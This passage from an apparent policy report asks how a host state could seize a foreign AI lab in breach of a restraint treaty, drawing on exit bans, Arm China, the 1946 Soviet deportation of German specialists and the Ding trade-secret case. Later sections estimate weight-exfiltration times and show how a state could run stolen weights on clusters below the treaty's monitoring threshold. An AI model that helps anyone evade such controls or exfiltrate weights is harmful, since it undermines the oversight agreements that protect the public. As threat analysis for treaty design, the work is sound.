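The case also involves a government that the test case leaves out. Suppose that 50 of the 400 researchers are citizens of a third country that also imposes exit bans. If any of them went home to visit their parents, that country could stop them from leaving, whatever the host state and the parent company wanted.

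### The law behind China's exit bans

China's Exit and Entry Administration Law, in force since 2013, lists the people border officers may stop from leaving. For Chinese citizens, the list includes criminal suspects, people a court has barred because of an unfinished civil case, and anyone a central government department judges may endanger national security and interests. The grounds for foreigners are criminal suspicion, unfinished civil cases, unpaid wages and any others set by laws and regulations, with no similar open-ended security ground. Under this law, a ministry could stop a Chinese researcher from leaving, but stopping a French colleague would require an investigation, a lawsuit or another legal ground.

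That may not be much of an obstacle in practice, because the police can open an inquiry into leaked trade secrets or illegal exports with little evidence, and a business rival or former employee can sue. In July 2025 China stopped a Wells Fargo banker, an American citizen, from leaving, and the foreign ministry said she was involved in a criminal case. The bank suspended staff travel to China.

China has added several powers since the Manus dispute began. Two decrees of April 2026 allow exit bans on employees of foreign companies that help enforce foreign sanctions against China, according to The Jerusalem Post. That could cover a lab manager who follows headquarters' instructions on export controls. Since July, rules on outbound investment have barred investors from exporting forbidden technology by sending technical staff to work abroad or training people across borders, according to Business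 Standard's *China expands curbs on foreign deals, tech transfer after Meta-Manus block*. Those rules seem aimed at moves like the one Manus made in 2025.

A third measure, State Council Order 841, took effect on 15 September. Citizens who break technology export rules and so endanger industrial or technological security may be barred from leaving the country, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China can block citizens from leaving the country over national security* (2026). A citizen who endangers national security by breaking the law overseas faces a ban of six months to three years, starting from the date of return. Zhou (2026), in *China's new exit and entry regulation*, notes that the order sets no fixed limit on how long the technology-related bans can last.

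Song and Guan (2026) stress in *In-Depth Analysis of State Council Order No. 841* that the new ground requires a violation, so working in a sensitive job or for a particular employer is not enough. The Chinese internet regulator has also said that ordinary travellers have nothing to fear. The violation requirement limits the order, but it matters less for a researcher at a foreign-owned lab, because her job is to send technical results to headquarters abroad, and a broad reading of the export rules could make much of that a violation. The older security ground, which needs no violation, remains available. The business consultancy TIMEWELL (2026) had found no reported use of the new power by early November.

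China publishes no count of the people under exit bans. Safeguard Defenders, a human rights group, estimated in 2023 that tens of thousands of Chinese citizens were under one at any time. An academic study counted 128 foreigners held this way between 1995 and 2019. That figure includes only known cases and is surely too low, but it suggests that China has mostly used the bans on foreigners one by one, often over business debts, and that holding a few hundred employees of one company at once would be new.

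### Travel approval for AI researchers

China requires some AI specialists at private firms to get official approval before going abroad, even though nobody accuses them of anything. *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report that The Straits Times carried in May 2026, describes these restrictions on founders, researchers and executives at firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. China had long treated nuclear scientists and the heads of state companies this way before extending the restrictions to private firms. Officials reportedly choose people by their importance to the country, not just by seniority or employer.

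By late September the authorities had told some AI and chip executives that their spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). The reports rely on unnamed sources, and nobody outside the government seems to know how many people are on the list. None of the reports mentions staff of a foreign-owned lab, but a list based on a person's importance could include a Microsoft researcher in Beijing as easily as an engineer at Alibaba.

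A state planning a breakout would attract less attention by requiring staff to get approval for foreign travel than by imposing exit bans. Newspapers reported the Manus bans within weeks, and if a host state turned back several researchers at the airport in one month, the parent company would work out why. An approval requirement phased in over a year looks like routine security, and officials will approve most holidays. The state can then stop granting permission on the day it needs to.

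Bloomberg's reporters point out that travel restrictions may also lead engineers who hope for an international career to leave earlier, before anyone thinks them important enough to restrict. A host state that began restricting travel years before a breakout might therefore end up with a weaker lab to take over.

### Could the staff refuse, resign or leave?

Leaving is the easiest of these for a state to prevent. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects everyone's freedom to leave any country, but it allows restrictions set out in law that national security requires. China has signed the covenant but not ratified it. Britain has ratified it, and British governments have fewer tools for keeping people in the country. The home secretary can withdraw a British passport in the public interest, but a Canadian researcher in London would still have a Canadian one. Under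 the National Security Act 2023, ministers can restrict a person's travel, normally with a court's permission, if they reasonably believe that the person has been involved in hostile activity for a foreign power. Few researchers at Google DeepMind would fit that description, and the courts would consider each case separately.

Resigning is legal almost everywhere. A Chinese employee can end her contract with 30 days' written notice, without the employer's consent. In Britain the contract sets the notice period, with a statutory minimum of a week for most staff. An order that takes over the company does not change this, because the right to resign belongs to the employee.

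A state that wanted to forbid resignation would need a new law and would have to contend with the international ban on forced labour. China ratified the two main conventions in 2022. They exempt compulsory military service and genuine emergencies such as war, but one of them forbids forced labour as a way to mobilize workers for economic development, and forcing staff to work on a national AI programme would come close to that. A government already breaking a security treaty might not care, but it would still have to pass the new law or ignore existing law in front of several hundred educated employees who could publicize it.

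Refusing to work well needs no legal right at all, and officials would struggle to prove that anyone was doing it.

An exit ban can put pressure on staff who resign that it does not put on those who keep their jobs, because they cannot leave the country and need a new income. If the parent company has closed the lab, or has cut it off from the main cluster so that no serious work is left, the employers who want their skills are local. The state then does not have to order anyone to work. It can offer good pay and interesting problems on a national project and wait until people run out of savings or get bored. The parent could counter this by continuing to pay its stranded staff, since 400 salaries are a small expense for a company of Google's size. The host state could respond by freezing the company's bank accounts.

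Many local researchers would stay without an exit ban, while a foreign researcher's consulate and government will ask about her if she is kept from leaving. Most of the ban's benefit would come from keeping people who would otherwise leave for a better offer but would adjust to staying.

### Arm China: a manager the owners could not remove

A host state that co-opted a local manager would gain a working organization, with its building, contracts and payroll intact. The dispute over Arm China shows how hard it can be for owners to regain control of such an organization, although there is no public evidence that the state was behind that dispute.

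Arm, a British company then owned by the Japanese group SoftBank, designs processors and licenses the designs to chipmakers. In 2018 it sold 51 percent of its Chinese business to investors led by Hopu, a Chinese private equity firm. The new company, Arm China, had the exclusive right to license Arm's designs in the country and also developed its own products. Its chief executive was Allen Wu, who had previously run Arm's business there.

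In June 2020 Arm China's board voted 7 to 1 to remove Wu. Arm and Hopu said an investigation had found serious irregularities, including undisclosed conflicts of interest, which Wu denied. He stayed in his post even though Arm, the foreign shareholder, and Hopu, the leading Chinese one, both wanted him out. Arm China announced on social media that he was still in charge, and an open letter in the name of its employees asked the government to protect the company. According to press reports, Wu hired security guards who kept the shareholders' representatives out, and he dismissed employees who had sided with the board.

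He could do this because a Chinese company acts through its registered legal representative and its seal, or chop, a stamp that makes a document binding much as an authorized signature would elsewhere. Wu was the legal representative and had the seal. To register a successor, the owners needed paperwork with the seal or his signature, and he would provide neither. They could sue, but the courts were slow, and the local authorities did not settle the matter for nearly two years.

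The dispute ended in April 2022, when the board appointed two new chief executives, Liu Renchen and Eric Chen, and the authorities in Shenzhen registered Liu as legal representative. Liu came from a Shenzhen research institute with links to the government. Wu objected, but the change in registration had removed the legal basis for his position. By then Arm was preparing to go public and had moved its stake in Arm China to a company that SoftBank controlled. Arm's 2023 prospectus still warned investors that neither Arm nor SoftBank controlled Arm China's operations, and that Arm China had a history of paying late.

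China has since closed part of this gap. Under the revised Company Law, in force since July 2024, the new legal representative signs the application to register the change, so an ousted manager can no longer block it by withholding his signature. The registration office still has to accept the application. Wu stayed in place mainly because no authority forced him out, and a host state that approved of a local manager's actions could help him in the same way. It could do so without issuing an order, and could tell the home state, with some truth, that this was a dispute between shareholders. Nexperia's Chinese unit, which ignored its Dutch headquarters, got more open support, from a court and from the government's export block.

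Arm kept supplying designs to Arm China throughout the dispute, partly because China accounted for about a fifth of its revenue. The lab in the test case, by contrast, sells nothing locally and costs money to run, so its parent would lose little by closing the accounts as soon as the local director stopped answering.

Wu's defiance was public from the first day and gained him no new access to Arm's work. A manager who secretly served the host state could hire researchers the state recommended and send trusted people to ask for access to sensitive projects.

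### Hiring the researchers

The simplest route is for the host state, or a company it supports, to offer the lab's researchers better jobs. This requires no ban or disloyal manager, and it is legal in almost every country. Companies constantly hire from each other this way without any government's involvement.

Microsoft's Beijing lab has been losing people to Chinese companies for two decades. In 2015 four of its researchers published one of the most cited papers in the field, which introduced ResNet, a method for training much deeper neural networks. Jian Sun and Xiangyu Zhang went to the Chinese computer-vision firm Megvii, Shaoqing Ren helped found the Chinese self-driving car company Momenta, and Kaiming He joined Facebook in the United States. Jiang Daxin, a senior Microsoft engineering executive in China, left in 2023 to found StepFun, which trains large models. Some of the engineers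 who later turned down Microsoft's offer to transfer them abroad also moved to Chinese firms.

These people left by choice over many years. They had no right to take Microsoft's code, and their cases show only that a host state can slowly acquire expertise this way. A closure could speed this up. IBM shut its research and development operation in China in August 2024, affecting more than 1,000 staff, all of whom became available to local employers. It is not known how many went on to work in AI.

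Money would rarely be the obstacle to keeping staff. Paying all 400 researchers in the test case $1 million a year each, an invented figure, would cost $400 million a year, a fifth of what Meta reportedly paid for Manus. The host state could also offer citizenship to foreign staff and their families. It is less clear whether it could offer interesting work, because under a strict restraint agreement no legal employer could offer large training runs. A secret project with enough chips could then attract the researchers who had most objected to the ban.

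The parent company can slow this down with noncompete clauses, which stop former employees from joining a rival for a time. The press reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had put some of its staff in Britain under paid noncompetes of up to a year. Chinese law allows noncompetes of up to two years for senior managers, senior technical staff and others who know secrets, if the employer pays compensation. But the company would have to enforce these clauses in the host state's courts, and the host's legislature could void them.

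Foreign inspectors with the interview powers in Scher and colleagues' draft may be a greater risk to the host state than the parent company's lawyers. If 150 people left one lab and turned up at a government institute, or could not be found at all, the inspectors would have an obvious reason to ask why. They would find it much harder to notice ten people who said they had left to teach, and if only a few people at the lab know how to carry out a large training run, those ten may be the ones the host state wants.

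## Removing the scientists: the Soviet Union and German specialists after 1945

On one morning in October 1946, Soviet police and soldiers forced more than 2,000 German engineers, scientists and skilled workers onto trains to Russia, most of them with their families. From 1945 the Soviet government had already recruited several hundred German nuclear specialists, mostly through offers that few could safely have refused. Both groups stayed for years, so there is good evidence of what they contributed and what they held back.

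### The nuclear specialists of 1945

In March 1945 Lavrenty Beria, who ran the Soviet secret police, ordered search teams to find Germany's atomic scientists. Close to 40 Soviet atomic scientists went to Germany, although the Soviet Union's only atomic laboratory had fewer than 100 staff, according to *German Scientists in the Soviet Atomic Project* (Oleynikov, 2000). Oleynikov worked at a Russian nuclear weapons centre and drew on German memoirs and declassified Soviet papers. Within a week of the German surrender, Beria ordered officials to move German equipment to a Soviet lab, according to *German Role in Developing Soviet Nuclear Program Revealed in Newly Released Documents* (The Moscow Times, 2024).

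Manfred von Ardenne, an electronics inventor with his own laboratory in Berlin, agreed in writing to continue his research in the Soviet Union. On 21 May he flew to Moscow, expecting to sign an agreement for a new institute. Ten minutes after he left for the airport, nearly 100 soldiers arrived and packed his laboratory into about 750 boxes. Two Soviet physicists dressed as colonels asked Nikolaus Riehl, the leading expert on making uranium metal, to come to Berlin for a few days. Riehl wrote that the stay lasted 10 years.

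Others went more willingly. The Nobel laureate Gustav Hertz decided in 1944 to go, partly because he doubted that he could compete with American physicists. Heinz Barwich, who was 33 and had three children and no job, later said the decision had not been difficult. Many recruits expected to stay a year or two. The CIA's *Contributions of German Scientists to the Soviet Atomic Energy Program* (1957) describes initial contracts of five years and says the secret police recruited one group of about 400 scientists and technicians, some of them from prisoner-of-war camps. Most of the scientists did not get home until 1955.

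### The trains of October 1946

At first, the aircraft and rocket engineers worked for the Soviet Union in its occupation zone in eastern Germany. Their work there broke an Allied agreement to destroy Germany's military industry or bring it under control. On 29 April 1946 the four occupying powers adopted a law that dissolved military research organizations and banned applied research on rocket engines. In June an American general called for a commission to inspect every zone.

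Sobolev and Khazanov argue in *German Specialists in the USSR* that this pressure led the Soviet government to move the work to Russia, where inspectors could not follow. This is the closest precedent for a breakout that uses foreign specialists, because a party to an arms agreement was doing forbidden work and moved the people doing it out of the inspectors' reach. The government also had reasons other than fear of inspection, since the first decree ordering the transfer of aviation specialists dates from 17 April, twelve days before the Allied law. Soviet officials also worried that the Germans were learning too much about the next generation of Soviet rockets, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *German A-4 team in Moscow*.

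Ivan Serov, the head of the Soviet secret police in Germany, planned the operation under the code name Osoaviakhim, after a Soviet volunteer organization. A few weeks beforehand, he told the heads of the design offices to list their most useful people and to keep quiet about it, so that nobody would flee to the West. The list had about 2,200 names. The aviation ministry was to get 1,250 of them, the armaments ministry 500 and the communications ministry 350.

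Early on 22 October about 2,500 police officers went to the specialists' homes with soldiers and interpreters and read out an order for their immediate transfer. Some of the Germans agreed to go, and soldiers took the rest by force. The specialists could bring relatives and furniture, and received between 3,000 and 10,000 rubles depending on their position. Smithsonian magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists* reports that 92 trains carried them.

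The officers promised five-year contracts. Two days later, 47 aviation employees complained to the minister that officials had rejected every attempt to put the promises about living conditions in writing. Helmut Gröttrup, who led the rocket specialists, dictated a protest on the train. Officials returned it in December and wrote that the Soviet Union had a legal right to deport Germans for its reconstruction. The Allies had agreed at Yalta in 1945 to take forced labour as reparations, according to Deutschlandmuseum's *Operation Ossawakim*.

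About 3,000 pieces of equipment, from machine tools to bathroom fittings, followed the aviation engineers to their new plants. Workers unloaded the rocket equipment beside the railway in the snow, where it began turning into scrap, and rival ministries grabbed drawings and instruments. The ministries also competed for people, and as many as 30 of Gröttrup's former staff ended up at other ministries. Within two weeks, officials had spread the Germans over 31 sites.

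Estimates of the number of specialists vary because they count different things. Serov's figure of 2,200 was a target. The historian Mick, in *Serving Two Dictators*, gives about 2,300 experts for that night and around 3,000 for the years from 1945 to 1947, including the nuclear recruits. Other accounts say that more than 2,500 specialists went in October. Some of these figures may come from confusion with the 2,500 police officers, but a looser definition of "specialist" could also explain the difference. Sobolev and Khazanov give 7,000 specialists, which must include families.

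Even the lower counts of German specialists include many people who were not scientists. Sobolev and Khazanov count 1,250 aviation specialists, of whom 567 were workers and only 31 had doctorates.

### Gröttrup's rocket team

Gröttrup was an expert on the guidance system of the V-2, the ballistic missile that Germany had fired at London. Wernher von Braun, who had led its development, surrendered to the Americans with most of his top colleagues, but Gröttrup turned down an American contract. His wife later wrote that it did not cover his family and that only the US Army could end it. The Soviets offered him work in Germany, and he had hundreds of people restarting V-2 production there when the trains came to take the specialists to the Soviet Union.

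By one Russian count, the Soviet Union deported 177 rocket specialists, of whom 24 had doctorates. Most of them joined NII-88, a new institute near Moscow, where Sergei Korolev, who later led the Soviet space programme, was designing his own missiles.

The Germans were most useful at first, when the job was to reproduce a rocket they had already built. In autumn 1947 Soviet and German engineers launched eleven V-2s from the steppe north of the Caspian Sea. In 1948 Soviet factories produced a copy, the R-1, entirely from Soviet parts, although it did not work reliably until 1950. Kokonos and Johnson (2019), in *The Forgotten Rocketeers*, think the R-1 was worth more as training for Soviet engineers than as a weapon.

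Gröttrup's team also proposed a new design, the G-1, a lighter missile with a longer range than the V-2. In September 1947 Soviet experts reviewed it, mostly favourably, but Korolev's deputy said that Korolev's own R-2 would be easier for Soviet industry to build. The reviewers approved the G-1 in principle and asked for more detail. They gave the same answer to later German proposals, and the G-1 was never built.

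Officials moved the rocket specialists to Gorodomlya, an island in a lake about 200 miles northwest of Moscow. By the start of 1949, all but two of the armaments ministry's 172 Germans were there. In December 1948, Gröttrup told visiting officials that further work on the G-1 was pointless unless his team could do experiments. Korolev was by then building a large network of factories and institutes, but the Germans could not test their ideas or work with anyone off the island, partly because of secrecy and partly because of rivalry. Boris Chertok, a Soviet rocket engineer who had recruited Germans after the war, recalled that Korolev saw them as potential competitors.

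Historians disagree about how much the island team's designs mattered. Willy Ley, a German-born rocket historian, wrote in 1968 that the Germans had built nothing for the Russians and introduced no innovations. Chertok said that the R-7, the rocket that launched Sputnik in 1957, bore no German "birth marks". Olaf Przybilski, a historian in Dresden, points out that the R-7's conical shape closely resembles shapes Gröttrup's team had proposed. Kokonos and Johnson add that Soviet officials judged a later German design, the G-4, better than a Soviet one but never built it.

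A similar shape is weak evidence of copying, but Soviet designers could draw on the German reports. According to Kokonos and Johnson, Chertok also acknowledged that German help had saved years of development work. That fits with what he said about the R-7 if most of the saving came from the V-2 and its Soviet copy, which seems the most likely reading. The first group of rocket specialists went home in 1951 and Gröttrup in November 1953, while some guidance experts stayed until 1958.

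### Why the Germans stopped trying

Many of the deported specialists worked hard for the first two or three years because they believed finishing their projects would get them home. When they finished, they received bonuses and new targets. Some on Gorodomlya began holding back as early as 1947. After 1949 many leading scientists refused new responsibilities, and their colleagues did what the job required but stopped offering ideas.

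Soviet managers could not do much about this. "Even totalitarian dictatorships cannot simply force experts to be creative," Mick writes. The courts sometimes punished open defiance. Karl-Heinrich Riewe, who had joined a strike at the nuclear site in Obninsk, received a 25-year sentence. But when thirteen specialists at another institute stayed away for a week after their contracts ran out, they were not punished, and they went back to work after the ministry extended the contracts by a year.

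Money did not solve the problem either. In 1947 Gröttrup earned 8,500 rubles a month, compared with 6,000 for Korolev and about 1,000 for an average Soviet engineer. He and his colleagues wanted a date for going home, and the government had good reason not to give one. Those who knew about recent Soviet work had to stay between one and five years after their projects ended, until their knowledge was out of date. The most cooperative could therefore wait longest. When Gröttrup refused to work on a new anti-aircraft missile, Johannes Hoch and several colleagues agreed to. The colleagues who joined Hoch returned to Germany several years after the others.

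Political loyalty seems to have mattered less than one might expect. At one armaments factory, some of the Germans celebrated Hitler's birthday in 1948, and a specialist there who said he could not live among enemies still got a good report on his work. Hostile staff could do routine work competently, at least while they hoped to gain from it.

Because the specialists were isolated from Soviet research, they slowly fell behind it and became less useful. By the early 1950s, the ministries were paying high salaries to people they no longer needed, and paying to guard them.

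### Where the nuclear specialists helped

Riehl's small group had the clearest success. According to Lowenhaupt's *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, a CIA history, Soviet scientists had made their first kilogram of uranium metal only in autumn 1944, whereas German scientists already had experience producing and casting it. Riehl and thirteen other German specialists set up production at Elektrostal, a town east of Moscow, with equipment from his old company. By mid-1946 the plant was making a ton of uranium metal a month.

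Riehl's team got some of its best ideas from others. It learned of a faster way to purify uranium, using ether, from the Russian translation of an official American report on the atomic bomb. A Soviet scientist suggested a better starting material for making the metal. The Germans made both ideas work in a factory within months. By 1950 the plant had nearly 10,000 workers and no longer needed the Germans.

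The other groups worked mainly on isotope separation, which concentrates uranium-235, the form that can be used in a bomb. Natural uranium contains less than one percent of it. In gaseous diffusion, pumps push a uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers, and the lighter uranium-235 passes through slightly faster. Two German teams designed better barriers that could work at higher gas pressure. Oleynikov estimates that these could more than double a plant's capacity if its compressors could handle the pressure. Hertz's institute also produced a mass spectrometer, which the Soviet plant used to measure how much uranium-235 its output contained.

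When the first diffusion plant failed in 1948, the authorities brought in Hertz, Barwich and the chemist Peter Thiessen. Moisture was turning the uranium gas into a powder that stuck inside the machines. Thiessen and a Soviet colleague proposed treating the inner surfaces with a heated mixture of fluorine and air. Even after the repairs, the plant could enrich uranium only to 75 percent. An electromagnetic machine by the Soviet physicist Lev Artsimovich enriched the uranium to the 90 percent that the bomb designers wanted. Von Ardenne was still struggling with the same method.

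Max Steenbeck, a physicist from Siemens, and Gernot Zippe, whom Soviet officials had found in a prisoner-of-war camp, developed a centrifuge that enriched uranium by spinning it as a gas. In March 1948, ten days before a deadline to show results or lose the project, they proved that it worked. The centrifuge was a major invention but came too late for the first Soviet bombs. The first small centrifuge plant opened in 1957, after Zippe had gone home.

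The nuclear specialists had more access to Soviet work than the rocket team did. Riehl sat on a council that planned uranium production, and Hertz could ask for research results from Soviet labs. But the CIA found that Soviet teams working in parallel on the same problems received the Germans' data and seldom shared their own. Oleynikov describes the Germans as experts who were available to help but not in charge. None of them designed the bomb. Von Ardenne said that when Beria asked him to build one, he offered to enrich uranium instead, because he thought that anyone who built the bomb would never go home.

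### How much time did they save?

The CIA estimated in 1957 that Riehl's group had probably sped up the production of uranium metal by 6 to 12 months. Igor Kurchatov, who led the Soviet bomb project, believed that the uranium his teams found in Germany had saved a year. Oleynikov says that German resources as a whole saved up to five years.

These estimates measure different things. Oleynikov's includes the specialists, the uranium and many German goods, such as calcium for making uranium metal, nickel wire for the barriers and most of the electronic parts in the test instruments. The uranium alone was very important. In May 1945 Kurchatov's laboratory had seven tons of uranium oxide, and the search teams then brought back about 300 tons of oxide and other compounds. The first Soviet reactor needed 46 tons, and the first plutonium-producing reactor needed 150.

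Five years is probably too high. It depends on how quickly the Soviet Union would have found its own uranium and bought or made the equipment, which nobody can know. Soviet spies had also obtained a detailed American bomb design, so the country did not need German help with the design. The CIA's figure also has problems, since it relied partly on people who had seen only one part of the programme. The agency also thought that a heavy-water plant at Norilsk in the Arctic, designed by the chemist Max Vollmer's group, was a success. According to Oleynikov, it was expensive and unreliable, and officials ordered its closure in 1962.

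The evidence suggests that the German specialists' own work saved the Soviet Union perhaps a year on its first bomb, and that the uranium and equipment saved more. The barriers and centrifuges helped later, when the Soviet Union was expanding its arsenal.

### Von Braun's team in America

The German rocket engineers recruited by the United States fared much better. Von Braun's team stayed together and became responsible for building rockets as well as designing them. Its members developed the Redstone missile (first flown in 1953), helped launch the first American satellite in 1958, and worked on the Saturn V moon rocket.

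Freedom does not explain all of this. Von Braun's team began in Texas under army supervision, with little money and no ambitious project. According to Mick, Gröttrup had better working conditions and more say over his work in 1946 than von Braun, because Stalin's government had already decided to spend heavily on missiles and the American government had not. The American team also had more of Germany's best rocket engineers, while only a few people on Gorodomlya had worked at the main German research centre. But the Americans eventually let their Germans run a large programme and become citizens, whereas the Soviet government never tried to integrate its specialists.

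The Soviet approach was not obviously worse than the American one for a state that wanted results quickly. The Soviet Union was flying its own copy of the V-2 in 1948, five years before the United States flew the Redstone, a larger missile. Coercing and isolating the German specialists worked well enough for copying a known design quickly, but it failed over the following years, when the Soviet state needed new ideas.

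### Does the comparison hold for an AI lab?

The Soviet Union was an occupying power taking reparations from a defeated state, so the German specialists it took had as little protection as the engineers the Americans recruited. Food was so short that steady rations and parcels for relatives could persuade people to sign up. The researchers in the test case would be much harder to persuade, and a host that moved them to a closed site would face protests the same day.

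The Soviet Union captured uranium, working missiles and large parts of the factories that made them, as well as the specialists. An AI lab's host might not get the equivalents. In the test case, the main cluster and the best weights are abroad.

The Soviet Union had capable engineers and physicists who could learn from the Germans, check their work and take over, so it could keep the foreigners away from its secrets. A host state with no AI programme would have no such team, so it would have to put the captured researchers in charge of the project and trust what they said about why a training run had failed. The countries that would gain most from seizing a lab would therefore also depend most on its staff's goodwill.

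Sending the staff home afterwards would also be risky. In the late 1940s Britain and the United States began a secret programme, DRAGON, to identify Germans in the Soviet nuclear project and find out when they would return, according to the National Security Archive, an American publisher of declassified documents. Zippe returned in 1956 and, with the consent of a Soviet representative, patented a centrifuge based on the Soviet work. American officials then funded him to repeat his experiments in Virginia. A Soviet engineer, Sinjov, later accused him of taking credit for other people's improvements. The design influenced enrichment plants in Europe and Japan, and Pakistan and Iraq also used the work. A host state that wanted to keep its methods secret would have to hold the researchers for years after it stopped needing them, while their families and governments campaigned for their release.

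## What a seized lab would give the host state

Suppose the host state in the test case has taken over the building and kept most of the 400 researchers in the country. The parent company will have closed their accounts, as Meta did with Manus's staff, so the lab can no longer reach the main cluster or the company's best models. The host still has the staff and their knowledge, 2,000 chips, and the files on the lab's own machines.

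Turobov (2025), in *What does AI sovereignty for the UK involve?*, argues that a government using AI on a foreign supplier's terms has only "rented access", which the supplier's home government can end through export controls or sanctions. He is writing about public services but also mentions DeepMind, and thinks Britain kept influence, but not control, over the capability it nurtured. In the test case, the parent could close its own accounts without a government order.

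### Which files would be on site

Model weights would be the most valuable files, and the leading developers say they restrict access to them. OpenAI said in June 2024 that an employee needed approval from more than one person to access its weights. Anthropic said in May 2025 that two people had to authorize such access and it had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights.

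The speed limit helps because weights are large. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top open models at about one terabyte. A connection of 1 gigabit per second could move that much data in a little over two hours. At 1 megabit per second it would take about three months, which gives the company time to notice.

These rules are weaker against a government that can give orders to the people who apply them. Two employees in the same building could approve each other's requests if the police had ordered them to. Anthropic's policy at the time did not require this level of security to stop sophisticated insiders, and a researcher acting on a government's orders could be one. A parent company could reduce the risk by requiring one of the two approvers to work in the home state. Outsiders also can't easily check the companies' descriptions of their own practice.

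Some copies may escape the rules. Barnett points out that a training run spreads the weights over many chips and saves many intermediate versions, so a developer would struggle to prove it had deleted every copy. A lab that adapts its parent's models on local chips could easily have such copies on its servers.

If the host did find a complete copy of the weights, it could run the model on very few chips. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them could hold a one-terabyte model, and the lab's 2,000 chips could run about 125 copies at once. Sixteen H100s is also the largest cluster that could go unmonitored under Scher and colleagues' draft, so the host might be able to run the model on a cluster that inspectors don't monitor. But developers of closed models rarely publish their size, and the company's best models may be larger than one terabyte.

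### One engineer's copies: Linwei Ding

Design documents, training code and experiment records are harder to lock away than weights, because many people need them for their daily work. In one US court case, the defendant was Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and had access to confidential information about its AI computing systems. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that he copied more than 2,000 pages to his personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. According to the original indictment, he pasted text from Google's files into a notes application on his work laptop, saved the notes as PDFs and uploaded them. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the material to his own computer.

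By then Ding had founded a company in China, Zhisuan, which planned to build systems for training large models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a company document claiming that it only had to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform. The stolen trade secrets covered Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. The Justice Department did not list model weights among them. Files like these would help a host state that could build or buy thousands more chips, but they would be much less useful to a state that had only the lab's 2,000.

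A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires a link to a foreign state. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions. He found no sign that Ding's colleagues in China belonged to the government, and thought the evidence suggested only "an intent to make money off the Chinese government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a year in prison minus one day (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). Ding is appealing. In October the US State Department sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

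Ding's case shows that one engineer with ordinary access can copy a great deal over a year before his employer stops him. It also shows how hard it is to prove state involvement. Prosecutors had Ding's pitches to investors and his application to a Chinese government talent programme, but the judge found the evidence insufficient. Governments can act on weaker evidence than a criminal court needs, so the other parties to a restraint agreement might not wait for proof. But a host state that got a lab's files through a willing employee could deny any part in it, and the employee would not have to fear prosecution at home.

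### What 2,000 chips could train

The length of a training run is the number of floating-point operations it needs divided by the number the cluster performs each second. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second. If a long run achieves 40 percent of that, the lab's 2,000 chips would perform 2,000 × 10^15 × 0.4, or 8×10^17, operations per second.

That assumption is roughly right. DeepSeek reported training DeepSeek-V3 in about two months on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. The formula gives nearly seven weeks for a run of that size, so it may slightly underestimate how long the host state would need.

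Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that xAI used about 5×10^26 FLOP to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025, but labels the estimate speculative. Finishing a run of that size in 90 days would take about 160,000 H100s, which would cost about $5 billion at the price Scher and colleagues give. The lab's 2,000 chips would take about 20 years. Training GPT-4 took an estimated 2.1×10^25 FLOP, which the same chips could perform in about 10 months.

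It would be much easier for the host state to break the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP than to reach the AI frontier, since the lab's chips would pass that limit in about two weeks.

These results assume that the host uses the original developers' methods. Better algorithms and data reduce the computing power needed to reach a given capability, by 3-fold to 60-fold per year in the published estimates that Barnett cites. The table shows how long the lab's 2,000 chips would need to match each model, depending on how much the lab's methods had improved over the original developer's.

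| Model to match | Original methods | After a 3-fold improvement | After a 60-fold improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 (5×10^26 FLOP) | 20 years | 6.6 years | 4 months |
| GPT-4 (2.1×10^25 FLOP) | 10 months | 14 weeks | 5 days |

The estimates vary too widely for a government to plan around them. Compounding the highest, 60-fold, for a second year would cut the Grok 4 run to two days, which is hard to believe, so that figure is probably a poor guide beyond a short period. If a restraint agreement banned research that made training more efficient, the host would also have fewer published methods to copy, and the lab's staff would have to find more improvements on their own.

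Recent models suggest that the 20-year figure is far too pessimistic for the host. In January 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, which Epoch AI estimates took 5.8×10^24 FLOP to train, about 1/86 of its estimate for Grok 4. The two models have almost the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The lab's 2,000 chips could perform the operations needed to train Kimi K2.5 in 12 weeks.

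The comparison with Grok 4 favors Moonshot. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) says that Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, and that Anthropic has accused Moonshot of training on the outputs of its Claude models. If the accusation is true, Moonshot relied partly on a rival's computing power. OpenAI's GPT-5 may be a fairer comparison. It scored slightly higher than Kimi K2.5 with about eleven times the computing power, based on Epoch AI's estimate of 6.6×10^25 FLOP for GPT-5, which is also speculative.

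Developers also use most of their computing power for experiments, not for the final run. Epoch AI found that even MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese companies that can copy their rivals' published ideas, spend much more on experiments than on final runs. If the host's team needed three times as much computing power for experiments as for the final run (an invented ratio), the work would take about 11 months instead of 12 weeks.

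### What the staff know

The 11-month figure also holds only if the lab's staff could do what Moonshot's engineers did. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) makes the best-known argument that tacit knowledge can determine what a state can build.

Part of MacKenzie and Spinardi's evidence comes from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. The physicists expected that making enough plutonium or enriched uranium would be hard and that turning it into a bomb would be simple. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because designing the bomb would be too easy. MacKenzie and Spinardi write in The Independent that the laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them doing engineering work that the physicists had underestimated.

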